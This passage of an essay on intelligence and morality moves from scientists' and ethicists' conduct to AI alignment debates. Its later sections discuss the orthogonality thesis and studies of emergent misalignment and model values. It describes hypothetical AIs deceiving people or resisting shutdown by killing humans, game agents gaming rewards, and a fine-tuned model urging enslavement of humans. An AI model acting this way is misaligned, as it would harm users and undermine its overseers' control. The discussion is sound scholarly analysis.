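One of Hassan's examples is a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light in a dark room. The light seemed to move, and people gave very different estimates of its movement, but their estimates converged on a false answer once they had to announce them to a group. To rule out this kind of agreement in the case of slavery, a historian would have to show that the arguments persuaded people who had nothing to gain by changing sides.

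Philosophers come closer to Parfit's conditions than wartime scientists do, because they have time to reflect and know one another's arguments, but they still disagree. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, whereas Kantians think some acts are wrong however much good they do. Brian Leiter regards such disputes as strong evidence against realism. Realists can answer that the disputes concern very abstract theories and that philosophers agree more about practical questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2025 study by Boespflug that found clear majorities in several debates in applied ethics. But a majority may reflect a shared education, so this evidence has the same weakness as the evidence from the history of slavery.

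Sarah McGrath argues that a belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. Her argument does not depend on ideal conditions or on denying moral truth. By her rule, neither Compton nor Franck knew in 1945 whether a direct attack on Japan was justified, since they had similar training and access to much the same information. The argument applies only where opinion is fairly evenly divided, so it does not undermine the belief that pain is bad. Other philosophers reject her rule, which by its own standard makes it hard for her to know that it is true.

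### Einstein and the Nobel disease

Even if there are moral truths, a talent for physics may not be the ability needed to find them. Einstein thought that science alone could not find them. In a short essay reprinted in Harris (2011), *My Friend Einstein?*, he says that scientific statements "cannot produce ethical directives". He thought that logic could still do a great deal once people had agreed on some ethical premises, which he compared to the axioms of mathematics. For example, the rule against lying follows from two more basic demands, to preserve human life and to reduce pain and sorrow, because lying destroys trust and without trust people cannot cooperate as human life requires.

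Einstein traced ethical axioms to an inborn wish to avoid pain and death, and to people's long experience of how their neighbours behave. He thought that people test them much as they test the axioms of science. Harris, who believes that science can discover moral truths, considers Einstein's essay close to his own view. It supports him only in part, because Einstein also says that for pure logic all axioms are arbitrary, and he credits new ethical ones to "moral genius". Nor does Einstein explain how an ethical axiom could fail a test. An astronomer's theory fails if a planet isn't where the theory predicts. Experience can show that a rule causes misery, but that counts against the rule only for people who already care about misery.

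If Einstein was right, scientific skill helps people work out what follows from their premises but gives them no special authority about which premises to accept. His two demands do not even settle whether a preventive war against the Soviet Union was justified, since supporters and opponents could both claim to be saving lives.

Scientific ability may not carry over to factual questions in other fields either. Pierre Curie took part in séances with supposed mediums. William Shockley helped invent the transistor and later tried to get the National Academy of Sciences to publish his racist theories. Basterfield and colleagues discuss him in their article on the "Nobel disease".

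Outside their own subject, laureates may be as easily misled as anyone else. These cases do not show that they are unusually gullible, since American polls often find that a quarter of adults believe in astrology alone. Hansson (2020) repeats a remark by the astronomer Martin Rees that ageing scientists can become administrators, go on doing mediocre work in their own field, or move into fields they do not understand. Rees thought the last was all too common. A scientist who changes field leaves behind the training and the critical colleagues that used to catch his mistakes, and the same would be true if he turned to ethics. This is only an analogy, though, because most of the laureates' strange beliefs were about facts. Shockley's came closest to ethics, and even he was wrong partly about genetics.

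### How ethics professors behave

Professional ethicists have training in ethics that physicists lack. The American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked whether this training makes ethicists behave better. Reflection might lead ethicists to moral truths and improve their conduct, lead them to moral truths without changing their conduct, or have no effect. It might also make them better at inventing excuses, so that they could behave worse than other people.

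For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a survey to 980 professors in five American states in early 2009, and 573 replied. The professors first rated acts such as eating meat on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour. Those using the online version could not go back and change a rating to match what they had admitted doing. For some questions the researchers also had independent records, such as how often each professor had voted. In a related experiment, they sent professors emails that appeared to come from students and counted the replies.

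| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said the typical professor need not give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to emails that seemed to come from students | 62% | 59% | 58% |
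| Votes per year in public elections | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The ethicists had stricter opinions than professors in other fields but behaved much the same. They were 41 percentage points more likely to call eating meat bad, but only 8 points less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. The self-reports about charity are hard to interpret. Philosophers outside ethics reported giving the least, yet they were the only group that seemed more willing to answer the survey when the researchers promised $10 to charity for each reply. They may have given no less than the others and reported it more honestly.

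*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 measures of conduct, many of them about small matters such as leaving rubbish behind at conferences. When every measure counted equally, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Pooling about 18,000 observations instead gave rates of 20.8% and 21.1%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −1.5 to +0.8 percentage points. Ethicists did worst on library books. Of the ethics books off the shelf, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books, though nobody knows whether ethicists had taken them. Ethicists were no more likely than other professors to act on their own stated opinions.

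These results make it unlikely that studying ethics has a large effect on everyday courtesy and civic duty. They do not show how ethicists would behave in a crisis, and Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they did not test whether ethicists are better at resisting "the call of false ideology and authority". Heidegger informed on Staudinger to the Nazis, but his case shows only that a famous philosopher can fail to resist. The comparison also assumes that future ethicists start out much like their colleagues. If people who find it hard to behave well are more drawn to ethics, studying it might improve them without making them behave better than other professors.

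Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. The ethicists there again behaved no better on most questions, but they ate less meat. Sneddon (2020) reports that 24% of the ethicists had eaten meat at their last meal, compared with 40% of other philosophers and 39% of professors in other fields. Moral reflection may change conduct on some questions, or people who already avoid meat may be more likely to become ethicists.

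Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, ran the survey in mainland China, with three extra questions based on Confucian virtues, including one about lying. The groups expressed similar opinions on most of the issues. However, only 8% of the professors they contacted replied, and ethicists were about three times as likely to reply as the others. Ethicists may be more conscientious about answering emails, but they may equally have found the subject more interesting.

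### Choosing a moral yardstick

The American ethicists' views on meat reflect better moral judgement only if eating meat is wrong. Someone who thinks it harmless could say that training in ethics had misled the ethicists. Calling a scientist immoral also assumes some moral view, and moral standards have changed a great deal since Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883.

Galton hoped that people could do kindly what natural selection did cruelly, and many educated people in the early twentieth century considered eugenics enlightened. In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a Virginia law that allowed forced sterilisation. Suppose that 60% of scientists and 40% of the public supported eugenics at the time (these figures are invented). An observer who approved of eugenics would take the 20-point gap as evidence that scientists had better moral judgement than the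 public, while one who disapproved would take it as evidence that they had worse. Similarly, the modern finding that abler people are somewhat more liberal on social questions is evidence of better judgement only to someone who already thinks those views are right.

Some criticisms of the eugenicists require no moral standard, so supporters and opponents of sterilisation can both accept them. Fisher went beyond the evidence when he treated differences in ability between social classes as largely inherited, as Haldane's warning in 1924 implied. There is also a tension between Fisher's insistence on consent in Britain and his warm words about von Verschuer, who had helped a German court decide whom to sterilise by force. Finally, if there are moral truths, as realists hold, and one geneticist called a policy right while another called it wrong, at least one of them was mistaken. Such a disagreement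 would show that able people make moral mistakes, but not who made them.

Other conclusions depend on the moral standard applied. A critic who objects only to force would condemn von Verschuer but might excuse Fisher's British proposals. A critic who thinks nobody should try to breed better people would condemn both men, and also Haldane, who signed the 1939 manifesto. Von Verschuer's work with Mengele is wrong by almost every standard in use today, so the choice of standard hardly matters in his case.

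A historian who wants to know whether intelligence helps people see past the prejudices of their time cannot judge them by those prejudices, because the scientists who conformed most closely would then score best. People can reasonably object to blaming the dead by modern standards, but eugenics had prominent critics in Fisher's lifetime. The writer G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, and Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, so a geneticist of his generation could not say that nobody had objected.

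The modern standard is not certain to be better just because it is later. Huemer would explain the rejection of forced sterilisation as moral progress. Part of the change looks like learning, since Nazi Germany showed what a government might do with the power to decide who should have children. But the Nazis also made the word "eugenics" shameful, which would have discredited the idea even if the arguments for it had been good. A study of scientists' morals could partly avoid this problem by grading each person by several standards, such as one that forbids only coercion and one that forbids any attempt to breed better people. If abler scientists scored higher on all of them, readers who disagree about ethics could still accept the result.

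## From human scientists to artificial intelligence

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the moral records of scientists as evidence about future machines. Most are asking about superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. If great ability brings good aims with it, such a machine would be fairly safe without special effort. Otherwise, its makers would have to give it good aims themselves, and a mistake could be disastrous.

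### Armstrong's list of scientists

*General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong's 2013 defence of the orthogonality thesis, opens with scientists and mathematicians whose ethics he calls "all over the map". He puts Oppenheimer on the left and von Neumann on the right, and calls Darwin humanitarian, Newton vindictive and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral. His examples of genuine evil are Lenard, Teichmüller, Ted Kaczynski and Shirō Ishii. Kaczynski, a mathematician, killed three people with homemade bombs, and Ishii ran Japan's wartime research on biological weapons.

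Armstrong says only that this list "hints" that high intelligence does not strongly affect ethics, and he admits that many scientists simply shared the attitudes of their time. Even this claim may be too strong, since a correlation of 0.3 between ability and morality would produce a very similar list. Armstrong then leaves ethics aside and argues about final goals, using "intelligence" to mean effectiveness at reaching them.

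Human variety matters more later in the paper, where Armstrong considers machines about as able as people. If engineers could copy a person's brain into a computer in enough detail, the copy would have that person's goals. So a machine of human ability could have any goal that any human has ever had. His examples range from saints to serial killers, and include the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. Hand-picked examples are acceptable here because the claim is only about what is possible. Armstrong adds in a footnote that the famous people in biographies show less than the full range, since their societies had to let them become famous.

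This argument does not extend to machines far more capable than people, but Armstrong makes other arguments about those. Suppose someone built a machine that could accurately predict the results of any action. A second machine of ordinary ability, with any goal, could use it to find the action that would best serve that goal. Together the two would behave like a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence must be good therefore has to explain why nobody could build the predictor, or why it would stop working when used for a bad goal. Armstrong also points out that people with immoral goals would try hard to stop their machine's goals from becoming more moral.

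Neither of these arguments relies on facts about scientists, so both would be just as strong if every great scientist had been morally good. Armstrong concludes that, in practice, designers cannot rely on high intelligence to produce good goals, though he does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could actually build.

### Aaronson's large angle and Yudkowsky's reply

The standard example of a superintelligence with a bad goal is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which turns everything, including people, into as many paperclips as possible. To deceive people, it would have to understand moral philosophy better than any human, yet never use that understanding to question its own goal. Aaronson thinks this combination is possible but far from trivial. He compares the machine to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science but now cares mostly about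 heroin. Such people exist, he says, but when intelligence and goals are that far apart, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart". He calls this view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that an AI might kill everyone, pointed out in the comments that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans. Humans share many emotions and desires and, in recent times, much of their culture. More intelligence may shift their aims in a good direction from that common starting point. A machine that started with alien aims could think about them just as carefully and settle on something quite different. On this view, the paperclip maximiser may well examine its goals, but that would not make it friendly to people.

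Yudkowsky's reply weakens the argument from immoral scientists just as much. Haber made poison gas partly out of loyalty to Germany, and many German biologists joined the Nazi Party to advance their careers. A machine need not have a country, a career or a fear of arrest. Even a thousand brilliant scientists, moral or immoral, would therefore be weak evidence of how often machines will turn out badly. The immoral ones are better evidence only of whether great intelligence can coexist with bad ethics, and Teichmüller's case alone shows that it can in humans.

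Today's AI systems might vary less morally than people do, because the companies that make them train them on human writing and then train them again to behave acceptably. If engineers instead picked machines at random from everything they could build, it would be reasonable to expect machines to differ even more than people, since minds as alike as ours already differ so much morally.

Aaronson replied that his evidence had to come from humans because he was only introspecting and blogging, and he doubted that anyone could learn much about future AIs that way. He also expected superintelligences to resemble GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, and to learn about the world and what they ought to do "as part of the same package". When another reader asked why he then trusted his human analogies, he said they only lowered his estimate of the danger.

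Aaronson has since become more worried. In his 2025 blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of the same name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he called for governments to be more cautious about AI. But he still did not know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in any way that matters in practice.

### Why moral knowledge may not change a goal

Leonard Dung's defence of the orthogonality thesis avoids the problem of human evidence, because it does not depend on how any person has behaved. Dung applies the gap between knowing and wanting to machines in four steps:

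1. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any person and write excellent papers on ethics.
2. What it learns will move it to act only if acting serves a goal it already has.
3. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, giving up that goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips.
4. So it would normally have no reason, by the standard of its present goal, to adopt a better one.

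Most of the argument depends on the second step, which is close to Hume's view that reason cannot produce a motive by itself. Readers who think that recognising a moral truth can create a new desire will reject that step.

People do seem to reconsider their deepest aims, and Dung gives two possible reasons why a machine might not. The first is that people's real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a political cause. Dung could reply that the cause is also one of their final goals, but then final goals are not just biological drives. The second and better reason is that training may fix an AI's goals by a process that has little to do with its reasoning, so a machine's goals may not respond to reasoning even if human goals do.

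### Railton on learning about right and wrong

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that moral learning and other learning may develop together. Dung quotes his suggestion that the capacities to respond properly to evidence and to moral considerations may have a common root. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If the two capacities do have a common root, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve other problems.

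Railton claims only that machines which become very intelligent would tend to become morally sensitive too, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. His view is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but if he is right, superintelligence is much less dangerous than the thesis makes it seem. Dung again answers that being good at moral reasoning is not the same as caring about morality.

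That answer works if Railton means only that an intelligent machine would know what is right. But responding properly to suffering might also require being moved by it. In that case Railton is making a claim about motives, which only evidence can settle. Dung partly accepts this. He says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that a machine needs particular goals to acquire certain abilities, and he leaves open whether very broad abilities require this.

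The human evidence offers Railton little support. Since psychopathy is almost unrelated to intelligence, people can evidently lose much of their concern for others and keep most of their general ability. Psychopaths may still lack skills that intelligence tests don't measure, such as learning from punishment.

### Whether a machine would reconsider its goals

Two other philosophers, Müller and Cannon (2021), argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for the danger of AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise, that a superintelligent machine is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, requires general intelligence, meaning a broad range of abilities like those people have. Its second premise, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, requires only instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. If they are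 right, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine able to work this out would not also realise that killing everyone is bad and that it should reconsider its goal.

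Dung grants that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but doubts that it would want to change it. Häggström (2021) agrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, arguing that a machine built to maximize paperclips would still judge any other goal, such as protecting ecosystems, by the number of paperclips it would produce.

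Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maximiser works out that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. A final goal can therefore change, but in this case the only reason for changing it comes from the old goal.

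The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not simply see that protecting ecosystems is a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent machine can have a stable, narrow final goal, which his critics deny. Müller and Cannon are right that a capable machine could ask whether its goal is worth having, but they still need to explain why the answer would matter to it.

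### Moral truths that motivate

One possible explanation is that moral truths themselves motivate those who know them. Häggström (2018) examined this idea in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, as a difficulty for a theory he broadly supports. The idea requires that objective moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them moves the agent to act. The third requirement is a strong form of motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. Häggström is sceptical that all three hold, and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

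Moral realism and internalism are each quite popular separately. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% did so for internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or rational in practice, and a machine might be neither.

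Dung assumes the strong version anyway and argues that it gives no protection. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a professor lectures brilliantly on ethics but feels no pull to do what he says is right, a strong internalist will say that he does not really judge those acts to be right and is only using the words as other people use them. The internalist must say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but that would not prevent the deaths.

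This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that internalism alone would make an intelligent machine behave well. It does not refute the full combination, which says that a sufficiently intelligent agent would gain genuine moral knowledge and the motive that comes with it. But that claim needs its own support, because it goes beyond the meaning of "judge" and predicts how every sufficiently intelligent mind would turn out, including one whose designers tried to prevent that outcome.

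Even if the prediction were true, people might not be safe. Suppose the right thing to do is whatever produces the most pleasure. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that a superintelligence might then have a moral reason to rebuild all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

Häggström adopts Armstrong's suggestion for making the dispute more testable, which is to picture a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects and revises it. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but it will always settle at the same point if every able mind is drawn to moral truth. There may also be several points where it can settle, in which case the outcome depends on where the machine starts.

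### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Most people have never heard of the orthogonality thesis, but they may still have assumptions about whether a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Myers and Everett studied these assumptions in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a 2026 paper reporting nine experiments with 3,895 participants, mostly British. In the five main experiments, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI.

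In one experiment, Myers and Everett described a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI to 362 people, first as having very low intelligence and then, after a breakthrough, as extremely intelligent. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI had. Participants rated him or it on a seven-point scale before and after the change. Ratings of moral competence, such as understanding moral norms and predicting harm, rose by about 2.4 points for both. Ratings of moral motivation, which covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI.

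In the last experiment, 365 people directly estimated how much the gain in intelligence would change each quality. The table gives the average expected change divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so a value of 1 means the average expected rise was as large as the typical spread in the answers.

| Quality expected to increase | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
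| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The participants therefore inferred good goals from skill at reaching goals, which is the inference Dung warns against. Their expectations about people also went beyond the evidence. They expected Tom to care noticeably more about others, but in large personality studies, intelligence has almost no correlation with agreeableness. However, they also expected a more intelligent machine to be more dangerous, so they were not simply complacent. The results on danger were inconsistent across the nine experiments.

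The design may exaggerate the effect. The agents in these two experiments began with very low intelligence, and participants may have thought that someone so limited could hardly care about fairness. They might expect a much smaller moral gain from making an already intelligent machine more intelligent. Some may also have assumed that an advanced AI's developers would train it to behave well, although the text mentioned only a gain in intelligence.

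The participants' guess may be roughly right for today's AI systems, for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. Myers and Everett cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which more capable models agreed more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that a capable model without it does not show the same agreement.

### Experiments on AI models

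Researchers can do something like changing a machine's values while keeping its mind the same, which historians cannot do with Haber. Dung's example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Programmers can choose almost any reward, as long as the program receives it often enough to learn. Some game-playing programs have become extremely good at collecting points by doing things that made no sense as play, such as moving in circles forever. In such systems, the programmer sets the goal, and the program's skill at reaching it develops separately.

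Language models can be compared more closely with people because they learn from enormous amounts of human text. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, none of which discussed ethics. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave users harmful advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same flawed code also did not have it when the user in the examples asked for the code for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to have mattered.

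The model kept most of its general knowledge and fluency, although this kind of training can reduce some abilities. The experiment shows that values can change without a comparable change in intelligence. Comparing two scientists can't establish this, because they may also differ in ability. However, "values" here means a pattern of answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model wants anything.

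The result counts against Aaronson's claim that separating intelligence from good aims takes real effort, because six thousand examples are very few compared with the text a model initially learns from. The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in a model that had gone wrong in this way.

Training in one kind of bad behaviour made the model behave like a villain in general, rather than giving it an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. This suggests that it had learned from human writing which kinds of conduct go together. Wang's group found that a pattern of activity inside the model helped to control the change, and that the same pattern was strongly active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. This gives some support to Aaronson's view that such systems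 learn how to behave as they learn about the world, though what they learn can evidently include how to behave badly.

Other researchers have asked whether models come to share values as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had many models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, and estimated from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models chose more consistently, and their values were more alike. Historians have never been able to make this kind of comparison, in which every subject answers the same questions and has a separate score for ability.

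Some of the shared values were bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that a human life was worth more in some countries than in others. So the convergence does not show that more capable models were approaching a moral truth. A simpler explanation is that companies train their models on much of the same human text and then correct them in similar ways. The estimates of these values may also be less stable than they look, because Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in how researchers present a question can alter the preferences a model expresses.

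Because these models learn from human text, they are less alien than the minds Yudkowsky imagined, and they cannot show what a machine trained without such text would value. They are also poor evidence that intelligence by itself improves values, since their developers usually change the amount of safety training along with the model's size. For a better test, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same text, without any training in good conduct, and compare their choices. If the larger models chose better, the researchers could repeat the test after removing as much moral discussion as possible from the text.
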